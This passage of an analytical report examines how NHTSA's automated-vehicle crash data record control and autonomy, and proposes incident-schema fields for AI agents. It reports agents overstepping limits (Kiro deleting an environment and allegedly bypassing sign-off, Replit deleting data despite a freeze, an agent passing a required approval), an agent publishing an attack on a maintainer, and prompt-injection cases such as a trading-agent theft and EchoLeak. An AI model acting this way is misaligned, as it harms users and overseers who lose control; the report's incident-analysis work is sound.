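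Jang gave a similar task to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study kept only reports marked "verified engaged", but based on the narratives, the model classified the automation as off at impact in 174 of the 2,668 incidents (6.5%). It is unclear how many of these classifications are right. Jang also scored the model against the companies' own entries, and it matched them on engagement 93.3% of the time. The remaining 6.7% is about the same number of incidents, so the paper seems to count the same disagreements as model errors in one part and as grounds for excluding incidents in another.

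The studies measure how often an "engaged" entry would mislead someone who took it to mean that the automation was driving at impact, not how often the entry is false. If a driver took control 20 seconds before the collision, the crash is reportable under the 30-second rule, and "engaged" is the expected answer. The two figures are not directly comparable. Teoh and colleagues treated a last-moment takeover as automated driving, while Jang's model classified control at the moment of impact. That difference alone should have made Jang's figure higher. It is lower, perhaps because Jang had already removed reports without the "verified engaged" status and because the filings Jang used cover a longer period.

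### Two entries for an empty driver's seat

For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo entered "None" as the driver or operator type, while Cruise entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)". A researcher who selects only "None" to find driverless crashes will therefore miss those Cruise entered as "Remote". In Jang's data for 2021 to 2024, selecting "None" returned 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including "Remote" raised the total to 576.

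Differences in how companies code the operator can create false findings about control, for example that remote operators make crashes worse. Teoh and colleagues judged that 34% to 37% of crashes coded with a remote operator were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a reasonable person to report to the police, compared with 17% to 19% of other crashes. This comparison cannot separate the effect of a remote operator from differences between the companies, because every crash coded "remote" was Cruise's and every crash coded "none" was Waymo's.

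Both companies' entries may be defensible, since "remote" covers both a person who steers the car and one who only advises it. In its comments to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for separate, carefully defined values for these two roles.

Company practice also affects the measures of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. The automated vehicle was usually the one hit, often while stationary, so damage alone can't explain the gap. Jang attributes it to fleet operators towing any car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share for automated vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the sample.

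The form also has no field for whether anyone was in the car. Jang inferred this from the seat belt question, which has a "no passenger" answer. About 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle, in which no occupant could be hurt. These empty vehicles accounted for around 42% of the apparent difference in injuries between automated and human-driven cars.

### What companies can withhold

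Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative and two other fields confidential, and in 2022 NHTSA reported that several had done so. The senators' June 2026 letter describes Tesla as the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes.

Redaction has had little effect on ADS research so far. Teoh and colleagues dropped only two of their 977 incidents because the narratives were too incomplete. Redaction does more harm in the Level 2 data, where the handoff between driver and car is usually the main issue.

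Jang compared the published narratives with the coded fields and found many facts missing from the narratives. Of 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency, at least 237 narratives never mentioned the police. Of 112 crashes with an air bag deployment, at least 20 narratives left it out. The wording may also favor the company. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model used to read the companies' narratives classified only seven that way. Model error probably explains some of this gap, but researchers who code control from narratives alone should still expect a bias toward the company's version.

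NHTSA says that federal law forbids it to release protected information and that it will keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims. The senators reply that the agency's chief counsel can reject a claim, and ask why NHTSA lets Tesla's redactions stand. IIHS wants a ban on redacting entire narratives. It would also help if the form required companies to enter each change of control in coded fields, because they could then redact trade secrets from the narrative without hiding who was driving.

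### Crashes without miles

The order collects no data on exposure, the amount of use against which incidents are counted. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They could make this comparison only for Waymo because the other companies publish few or no mileage figures.

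Researchers who need a crash rate have to estimate the miles driven. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 crashes per million miles. It estimates the mileage from the company's published milestones and divides it among the cities by their shares of Waymo's all-time total. This gives Austin 10.2 crashes per million miles and Phoenix 2.9. Phoenix has had a public service since 2020, so its all-time total includes many miles from earlier years. The method probably assigns Phoenix too many recent miles and Austin too few, which would exaggerate the difference between their crash rates.

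The mileage estimate in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) is less reliable. It scales Waymo's total of roughly 170 million miles up to the whole industry, using the average of Waymo's 49% share of the miles in an industry count and its 68% share of the crash reports. Used separately, these shares give industry totals of 347 million and 250 million miles. Treating a share of crashes as a share of miles is also circular, because it assumes all companies crash equally often, which is what a crash rate is supposed to test.

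Without public mileage data, researchers must rely on the rates that manufacturers choose to publish, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out. Those rates use the manufacturer's own definition of control. According to the senators' letter, Tesla counts a crash as involving Full Self-Driving only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. If a driver switched it off ten seconds before hitting a wall, the crash would appear in the federal file but not in Tesla's rate.

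### The break in June 2025

When NHTSA began sorting its charts by the system engaged instead of the system the car had, some crashes moved from one chart to the other. For example, a test car that had an ADS but was running only Level 2 ADAS when it crashed would have counted under ADS in the old charts but counts under Level 2 in the new ones. A fall in the ADS count could therefore come entirely from the new rule.

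NHTSA changed the reporting thresholds at the same time. Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow no longer enter the file, and neither do many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit an ADS car. Researchers can partly correct for the break in the data by sorting old reports by the system engaged, which the archived files also record, and by removing old Level 2 crashes that would not qualify today. These steps do not correct companies' earlier mistakes about which system was on.

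### NHTSA's replies in May 2026

NHTSA received 14 comments on its plan to renew the collection. Most supported the order and asked for changes. The agency kept the order as it was, and gave these reasons for turning down the main requests:

| Request | NHTSA's reply |
|---|---|
| Fleet mileage | It would change the focus of the order and add to the burden. NHTSA can ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation. |
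| Specific SAE level | NHTSA can ask for this in a follow-up investigation too. |
| Near misses and successful automated interventions | Reporting events without an impact would increase the burden. |
| Independent verification | It is unnecessary for now, and would delay reports and add work. NHTSA also checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. |

NHTSA describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for safety defects and says it did not design the program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The senators answered that this description "confirms the problem", since companies advertise safety statistics that the regulator lacks the data to check. Both positions are reasonable. An inspector looking for a faulty braking system can learn a lot from five similar crashes without knowing the mileage, but a city deciding whether to admit a robotaxi company needs the mileage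 too.

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year at about two hours each, for a total of 19,208 hours, down from its estimate of 31,319 hours for the earlier version of the order. It puts the labor cost for the whole industry at about $2.4 million a year. If each of the 67 companies expected to report ADS crashes also filed its mileage every month, and each filing took as long as a crash report, the extra work would come to 1,608 hours a year, an increase of about 8%. Burden is therefore a weak reason to refuse mileage reporting for ADS. It is a better reason for Level 2, because the relevant figure is miles driven with the system on, which many private cars can't supply.

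NHTSA's refusal to collect reports of near misses is harder to assess. Companies would need a definition of a near miss, and those with the best sensors would report the most, which would worsen the reporting bias that differences in telemetry already create. But without near misses, the data include takeovers that failed to prevent a crash and almost none that succeeded. NHTSA may revisit these questions in the permanent regulation it is planning.

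### Problems with the form and problems with incentives

An error that an honest and careful company would also have made suggests a fault in the schema or the rules around it, which NHTSA could fix by rewriting definitions and fields. Waymo and Cruise, for example, could both have been honest and still have entered different codes for an empty seat. The duplicate reports, the missing mileage and the break in 2025 are faults of the same kind. The mix-ups between ADS and Level 2 probably are too, because companies trying to make themselves look better would have been more likely to make mistakes in one direction.

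Cruise's false report was dishonest, and an extra field on the form would not have guaranteed the truth. Penalties can deter such omissions only if someone discovers them, which is a reason to keep evidence that the reporting company doesn't control, such as police reports and a second company's account.

Even a careful manufacturer would miss crashes if its cars had poor telemetry, but the order also lets manufacturers remain unaware of crashes without penalty. Similarly, the form puts the history of control in a field that companies can redact, and some have a reason to redact it. It would be better to change these incentives by requiring companies to look for crashes and making the control fields public.

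Readers are responsible for some misuse of the data. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that data collected for monitoring mislead people who use them to rank systems. They want anyone making such a comparison to state beforehand what outcome, exposure and operating conditions it covers. This is sound advice, but it would not have helped much with the control fields, because a reader who only wants to know who was driving in a single crash is using the data as intended and can still get the wrong answer.

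## Recording who or what was in control

The SGO asks for one operator type per crash, and even with that short list Waymo and Cruise gave different answers for the same empty seat. An AI agent's task can involve more parties, so an agent schema needs a longer list and a rule for when each value applies. The rules could look like this:

| Controller | When to enter it |
|---|---|
| User | The user specified the harmful action and the agent carried it out |
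| Approver | A person or an automated check let through an action that would otherwise have stopped |
| Deployer | The organization running the agent fixed the action in advance, for example in a scheduled job |
| Developer | The company that built the product changed it in a way that dictated the action |
| Agent | The agent chose the action |
| Sub-agent | An agent started by another agent chose the action |
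| Remote operator | A person supervising from elsewhere steered the agent or took over from it |
| Attacker | Text planted in a web page, email or file specified the action and the agent carried it out |

A person who approves an agent's command is the controller, but an entry that names only the approver does not show where the command came from. The record should therefore have one field for who or what chose the action and another for who approved it.

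Deployers and developers make many decisions that contribute to harm, but they are rarely in control when it happens. One exception was in May 2025, when someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to instruct it to give a specific response on a political topic. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's statement about it. Whoever wrote that instruction had decided what Grok would say, so "developer" fits better than "agent".

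A field that offers only "human" or "AI" would misclassify many cases. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who reached the dashboard of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody noticed the queued instructions until 55.5 ETH, about $106,200, had left the wallet. Entering "AI" for this case would leave out the thief, and entering "human" would suggest that the owner had made the transfer.

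When an agent acts on planted text, who counts as the controller depends on how much the text left the agent to decide. If an attacker hides an instruction to send a certain file to a certain address and the agent follows it, the attacker is the controller. If a web page contains false information and the agent chooses a harmful action in response, the agent is the controller and the page is one of the causes.

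Some technical standards define control differently. ISO/IEC 8200, which covers the controllability of AI systems, requires the controller to be external to the system but not necessarily human, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. That definition suits an engineer who wants to know whether anybody could have stopped the agent. An incident schema also needs a value for an agent that chose an action while nobody was watching.

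### Whose account and whose permissions

The account name in a log may not show who was acting, as with Amazon's agent Kiro. For each consequential action, the record should therefore give the account, the person or system using it at the time, its permissions and who granted them. Pustozerova and colleagues also want reports to track delegation from one component to the next, so that investigators can find where a breach began.

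An agent's permissions help distinguish failures that need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access, meaning more tools or privileges than the task requires, as a factor in incidents. If an agent deletes a database using access it needed for its work, it has made a bad choice. If it never needed that access, restricting its permissions could have prevented the deletion without improving the agent.

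The person making the request may not be the agent's owner either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers who was responsible when an agent acted on a non-owner's request: the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organization that deployed the agent. The paper argues that current agents lack the verifiable identity and reliable authentication needed to settle such questions. Even without these, a schema can record the requester separately from the account owner and allow "identity not verified" for both.

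### Four roles in the Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to code who or what was in control in incidents involving AI agents. It collected 602 candidate reports and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record has exactly one causal role.

| Causal role | What it covers | Records | With realized harm |
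|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The agent took the consequential step | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| AI was the target | Somebody attacked or exposed the AI system | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| Human acted on output | A person relied on what the AI produced | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Elicitation only | Somebody merely got the AI to produce a response | 2 | 0 |

"Realized harm" means that a real party suffered a consequence. A researcher who shows that an attack works on a live product has normally demonstrated only a capability. The percentages depend heavily on how cases become public. Security researchers publish many weaknesses in agents before anyone exploits them, whereas a person's reliance on bad output probably attracts attention only after it has caused harm. The percentages are therefore not evidence that acting on AI output is more dangerous than letting an agent act.

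The roles describe the AI's part in an event, which overlaps only partly with who was in control. "Agent acted" covers both an agent that obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction and one that went wrong on its own. Only 82 of the 380 records belong to the Registry's class for failures with no adversary. Other fields record how the event began, so a researcher can tell some of these cases apart, but the role field has no option for an approver or a deployer. Permissions are a bigger gap, because the tool access field that Kumar and colleagues included is "unknown" in all 487 records.

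### What the contested records do to the results

Some cases are hard to place even with four roles. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes a crash of Amazon's retail website to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki. "Advice" suggests that a person followed it, which would make the role "human acted on output". A coder who read only the headline might instead think the agent made the change.

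Kumar and colleagues mark such doubts with a separate flag, "agency debatable", which 113 records carry. The flag appears on 65 of the 380 records coded "agent acted" (about a sixth) and on 48 of the 107 records in the remaining roles (nearly half).

Researchers can use the flag to check how much a result depends on contested labels. Among all records coded "agent acted", 33% involved realized harm. Without the contested records, the share is almost the same, at 32% (100 of 315). This doesn't show what would happen if the contested labels were wrong, so Kumar and colleagues also reassigned all 113 contested records in whichever direction would move the share furthest.

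- For the lowest share, every contested record without harm counts as "agent acted" and every contested record with harm goes elsewhere. The result is 27%.
- For the highest share, the contested records with harm count as "agent acted" and those without harm go elsewhere. The result is 42%.

The published percentages imply that about half of the contested records involved harm. On that basis, the share of records involving harm ranges from 100 out of roughly 371 to roughly 157 out of 372. The true share is unlikely to be at either end, because all the mistakes would have to run in the same direction. Claims that hold at both ends, such as "most public records of agents acting involve no realized harm", don't depend on how the disputes are settled.

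Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds don't describe sampling uncertainty. They also don't account for wrong labels that nobody flagged or incidents that never became public, and they can't provide a failure rate because the Registry has no exposure data. The flags depend on the judgment of a small team. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second reviewer could see the original answers while checking them, so there is no measure of how often independent coders would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

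A yes-or-no flag also doesn't record which alternative the coder had in mind. "Agent, or possibly the operator" is more useful than "agent, debatable", and it would let researchers compute narrower bounds by moving each record only to roles that somebody had proposed.

### The Kiro outage

The dispute over the Kiro outage of December 2025 was about cause, but it can be mistaken for one about control. According to GeekWire, it began when the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

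In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this "not an AI autonomy issue".

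In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't say who chose to delete the environment or whether the engineer approved the deletion. Kiro could therefore have chosen the deletion even if the engineer's permissions were the main cause. Amazon's comparison with manual work is only partly convincing. An engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but would have had to decide to delete the environment first. Narrower permissions would limit the damage from mistakes by either an engineer or Kiro, while restrictions on what Kiro may choose would address only Kiro's mistakes.

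The accounts also differ on the missing second approval. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a required two-person sign-off. According to the employees' account in Techzine, the engineers did not need a second person's approval in this case, although they normally would have. Amazon says it has since added mandatory peer review for production access, which fits the employees' version better. The difference matters because an agent bypassing a working control is more worrying than nobody having applied the control.

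Even the number of incidents was in dispute. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company was disputing which part of its business was involved, so a database of AI incidents might still need to count the event.

Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer "user error", since it sells agentic tools to its cloud customers, as GeekWire points out. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check their account either. A later episode suggests that databases should keep old versions of a company's explanation. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on an internal Amazon document that had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document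 was written for. Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The deletion doesn't prove that the first version was right, but a record with only the final version wouldn't show that the attribution had changed.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Kiro used a person's identity, whereas the agent known as MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, and at first nobody could tell who was behind them. The agent was built on OpenClaw and submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. After the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code in early 2026, an 1,100-word attack on him appeared on the agent's blog.

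Shambaugh collected the agent's public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and described it in one installment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had been active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but someone could still have told the agent to retaliate, and Shambaugh acknowledged that he could not tell. At that stage, the right entry would have been "agent or unidentified operator", with the GitHub account as the only known identity.

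The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published the operator's account in a later installment of The Shamblog's series. The operator said that the agent ran with very little supervision and that, when it mentioned a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

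In that account, the operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this means the operator steered the agent, but the surrounding denials make it likely that a "not" is missing. A coder should keep the original wording and note the likely typing error, since correcting it silently would hide the ambiguity about whether the operator steered the agent.

Shambaugh then gave his own odds:

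- 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it. Besides the activity pattern, he cites the speed of the work and the differences in style between the agent's posts and the operator's.
- 20% that the operator ordered it or saw it coming and approved. The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours, and may have invented the supporting documents.
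- 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent.

These are the victim's judgments, but they are more informative than a single label because each comes with reasons that a reader can dispute. Shambaugh also divides the 75% by who wrote the combative lines in the agent's "soul" file, which set its personality and told it "Don't stand down". The operator may have written them, or the agent may have added them while editing the file. In either case the agent was the controller when the post went up, but the difference matters a great deal for fault, because an operator who wrote those lines had made a quarrel more likely.

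The AI Incident Database (2026) files the case under a title that says the agent "Allegedly Published" the post. The word "allegedly" is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't tell a reader whether the doubt concerns the publication, the agent's independence or its existence. Separate fields would make this clearer:

| | Kiro outage | Attack on the maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the action | Kiro, according to the newspaper's sources | Probably the agent, possibly its operator |
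| Who released it | Unknown | Nobody, according to the operator |
| Account | An engineer's role | The agent's own accounts |
| Permissions | Broader than expected, according to Amazon | Publishing posts and comments |
| Who deployed the agent | Amazon | An anonymous individual |

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas in a moral crumple zone the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

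One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. They had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and inferred it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

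A control field would not have corrected that headline. The operators' decision to shut off the pumps did take effect, so "operator" would have been the right entry. The public lacked an account of the instruments and of the managers who had let a known fault with the filters continue. A control field would have helped in a case Elish discusses, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was facing possible manslaughter charges when Elish wrote, although her job was to monitor a car that was driving itself. An entry of "automation" would have made clear that the car was in control, which the presence of a person at the wheel obscured.

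Amazon's phrase "user error" could also create a crumple zone, because it points to the engineer when somebody else may have given the role too many permissions. Recording who granted the permissions would show whether the engineer could have known about them.

### Blaming the machine

People also make the opposite mistake and blame an AI system for choices made by the company that deployed it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 US participants acted as mock jurors in stories about harm from generative AI and divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to an agent that had deleted business data, and none to the company behind it because the company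 "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One person had originally given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, that person reduced the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

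In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or user took on some of the AI's share. Many of those participants had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift toward the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), which is the better measure of blame changing direction. This suggests that blaming the AI can leave a user or victim with more of the blame, though the figure may not carry over to a courtroom, where jurors would hear evidence and deliberate.

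*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that rules describing agents as things that "decide" shift accountability to a subject that doesn't exist, and that the people who configure the agents should bear all the responsibility. That may be a good rule for liability, but using it to code control would produce the same entry for an engineer who typed a deletion command and an engineer whose agent came up with one, even though the two cases call for different repairs.

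### Does separating control from fault help?

Separate fields help the person filling in the record. In the Kiro case, a coder can accept Amazon's point about permissions and still record that the agent chose the deletion. In the maintainer case, the coder can name the agent without excusing whoever wrote its personality file. The law sometimes makes a similar separation. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court held the employer liable for the combined 64%.

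Readers may still treat a control entry as a verdict on blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado gave 50 people a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a follow-up story where the user told the AI to do the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. Like the rules above, these participants distinguished the cases by who chose the harmful action, but they also used that distinction to assign blame.

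Carro and Lagnado also tested a version of the story that included the AI's developer. Participants saw the developer as an important cause and rated the user as less of one, but their rating of the AI did not fall. Naming the company behind an agent may therefore protect the nearest person from excessive blame without making people blame the AI any less. That is acceptable if blaming the AI doesn't let the company escape blame. In this experiment, blaming the AI more didn't require blaming the company less, because participants rated each party on a separate scale, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had participants divide a fixed total.

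Neither team tested an incident record with separate fields for control and fault, so the benefit to readers remains a guess. A cautious schema would still require any entry that lists an "agent" or "sub-agent" as the controller to name the deployer or state that nobody has identified one. An entry that lists a person instead would have to state what that person could see and change at the time.

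## Recording the autonomy setting

An entry that names the agent as the controller doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to act alone. If a user has switched off all approval requests and the agent then deletes files, the agent stayed within its settings, and the settings were too loose. If the settings required approval and the agent deleted the files anyway, a safeguard failed. Incident databases therefore need separate fields for permitted autonomy, which is what the settings allowed the agent to do alone, and effective autonomy, which is what it was able to do alone in practice.

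Pustozerova and colleagues include both in their list of reporting elements, as "theoretical" and "effective" autonomy. They treat tools the same way, with one entry for the tools an agent could have used and another for those it did use. They compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. They say theoretical autonomy is set in the design phase. That fits an agent with locked settings, but users of Claude Code can change the mode during a session. A record of permitted autonomy should therefore also include who chose the setting and when.

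### A setting for each type of action

Pustozerova and colleagues note that autonomy can vary by type of action, tool and point in the task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a research agent whose user can list beforehand which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent also asks for an access key that one of its tools needs and confirms the format of the final report, but it chooses its sources and data without asking. Recording a single autonomy level for the whole agent would hide which actions involved the user and which did not.

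In this invented example, a coding agent deletes a table of customer records while tidying up a project:

| Type of action | Setting | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Runs without asking | 60 reads, none reviewed |
| Edit code | An automated check must approve | 14 edits, all approved by the check |
| Change the database | A person must approve | 3 changes, of which 2 had approval |
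| Send email | Blocked | Nothing |

The agent took 77 actions, and a person reviewed two of them. The third row shows that the setting was strict and that the agent got past it once. Calling the agent "highly autonomous" would fairly summarize the action counts, but it would wrongly suggest that the user had given the agent too much freedom.

A record should distinguish at least three Claude Code settings: manual approval, auto mode and full automatic approval. The agent acts without a person's review in both auto mode and full automatic approval, but in auto mode a model reviews its actions, so an incident also means that the reviewing model did not block the harmful action. The entry should give the setting at the moment of the harmful action, because it may have changed since the session began.

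A typed instruction such as Lemkin's freeze does not change permitted autonomy. If a coder entered "no changes permitted", the record would wrongly imply that a lock existed and that the agent broke through it. The instruction should have its own entry, because ignoring an instruction is a different kind of failure from breaking through a lock.

Effective autonomy is also difficult to record when a person approves actions without reading them. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of designing agents that ask for approval. A database can record that somebody clicked "approve", but rarely what they understood. It seems best to count the click as review and to record what the person could see at the time. Otherwise coders would have to guess whether the person was paying attention, and they would probably guess that the person wasn't whenever the result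 was bad.

### Five scales and their coding rules

Researchers were grading automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to rank the risks of agents they build, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation. It cites the SAE driving levels as proof that such scales can support regulation. Someone classifying an AI incident can now choose from at least five scales, which differ in what the person should look at.

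*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) contains the OECD's scale. The person filing a report can enter the system's "maximum autonomy level" as human support, human in the loop, human on the loop, human out of the loop, or "other". The framework doesn't define these values. In common usage, a human in the loop has to agree before the system acts, a human on the loop can watch and step in, and a human out of the loop does neither. The word "maximum" means that the field records how much autonomy the system was permitted, so an agent that was allowed to act alone gets the top level even if a person approved the step that did the damage.

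The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a three-level autonomy scale for the AI Incident Database. It measures effective autonomy, because it describes how the system operated at the time of the incident. Level 1 is the most autonomous, so merging its numbers directly with a scale on which higher numbers mean more autonomy would rank the incidents backwards. CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, a year before the Replit deletion.

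CSET's middle autonomy level has two wordings. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, a human at Level 2 "actively observes the behavior" and can override the system in real time. The field definitions on the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page require only that a human *can* observe and override. The Tesla driver who had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes could have taken over at any time, so his crash is Level 2 under the second wording and arguably Level 1 under the first.

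Coders also need to know who counts as the human in the loop. A pedestrian who sees a robotaxi coming may be the only person on the scene, but is not supervising it. One simple rule is that the person harmed never counts, which stops coders from treating a victim's chance to get out of the way as oversight. Taken literally, though, this rule would exclude users who are also victims, as Lemkin was, even if they were supervising the system. A narrower version would count the person harmed only if the system had given them a way to approve or override its actions.

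Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement, so their scale measures permitted autonomy. Its five levels are named after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it or request changes, but may be unable to take over directly.
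4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs credentials or is about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the user can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

The label "approver" is easy to misapply because an agent that has to ask before every action has low autonomy in this scheme, even though its user may do little except approve. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which adopts the five levels, makes this clearer by limiting the approver's role to "specified risk scenarios".

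The "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent, so a sub-agent could be a level 2 collaborator with no person involved. An incident form would therefore have to state whether the user was a person. The scheme also separates autonomy from what Feng and colleagues call agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision. It has high autonomy but can do little damage, which is a reason to read any autonomy level together with the agent's permissions.

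Kumar and colleagues use four levels in the Agent Incident Registry and code the highest level of independent action shown in the event, regardless of how the product is marketed. Their levels partly measure who owned the task. For example, they label EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted email extract data, as "assistant", the lowest level. Nobody had to click on the email, but they chose this level because the user had started the interaction and Copilot had no continuing task of its own. A coder who considered only whether a person had reviewed the harmful step would have rated EchoLeak much higher.

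Wang and colleagues use only two bands of autonomy, based on the role people held at the moment of failure. Autonomy is low if the user was involved in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or observed. An agent that asks before every command could fit either band, because its user is involved every time but only by approving.

### One incident on every scale

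The Replit deletion is a useful test because Kumar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each published a code for it. The other entries below apply each scale's definitions to the reported facts.

| Scale | What the coder looks at | Entry for the Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | The system's maximum | Out of the loop, since it could delete data without asking |
| CSET | Operation at the time | Level 1 if someone had to be watching, Level 2 if being able to watch was enough |
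| Feng and colleagues | The role designed for the user | Probably consultant, level 3 of 5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | The highest level shown in the event | Semi-autonomous, level 3 of 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | The role people held at the failure | High |

The deletion ranks at the top of two scales, in the middle or just above it on two others, and could fall in either place on CSET's. Some of these differences arise only because the scales have different numbers of levels. Kumar and colleagues classified the deletion as "semi-autonomous" because the agent ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding task its user had given it. They reserve "fully autonomous" for cases like a posting bot that kept choosing and publishing text with nobody approving it at the time. Wang and colleagues' scale has no middle level, so both cases would be rated "high".

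The disagreement over CSET's level depends on the factual question of whether Lemkin was watching closely enough to stop the deletion. According to Wang and colleagues, he learned of it after it was complete, which suggests that he was not. The strict rule about the person harmed would also produce Level 1, because Lemkin would no longer count as the overseer.

A design-based scale and an event-based scale can rate the same agent very differently, as OpenAI's Operator shows. Feng and colleagues classify it as level 2 (collaborator), meaning the user can take over at any time. Wang and colleagues treat its unrequested purchase of eggs as a high-autonomy failure. They can both be right, since a product built for close collaboration may still complete a purchase before its user reacts. This mismatch is useful information that a database with only one autonomy field would lose.

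A conversion table cannot reliably translate one scale into another, because "semi-autonomous" in the Registry covers some events that would be on the loop in the OECD's scale and others that would be out of the loop. Recording the underlying facts would be safer. These include the autonomy setting for the harmful action, whether anyone reviewed that action, and how many actions the agent had taken since the last human input. Researchers could then derive the level on whichever scale they wanted, and old records would still be useful if the definitions changed.

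### How often coders agree

Researchers usually report agreement between coders as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people independently coded 139 of Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents. Their kappa was 0.95 for autonomy, higher than for any of the 12 types of failure, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. They then divided the other 556 incidents between them, so most of the labels had only one coder. In total, 453 incidents (65%) were coded as low autonomy and 242 (35%) as high.

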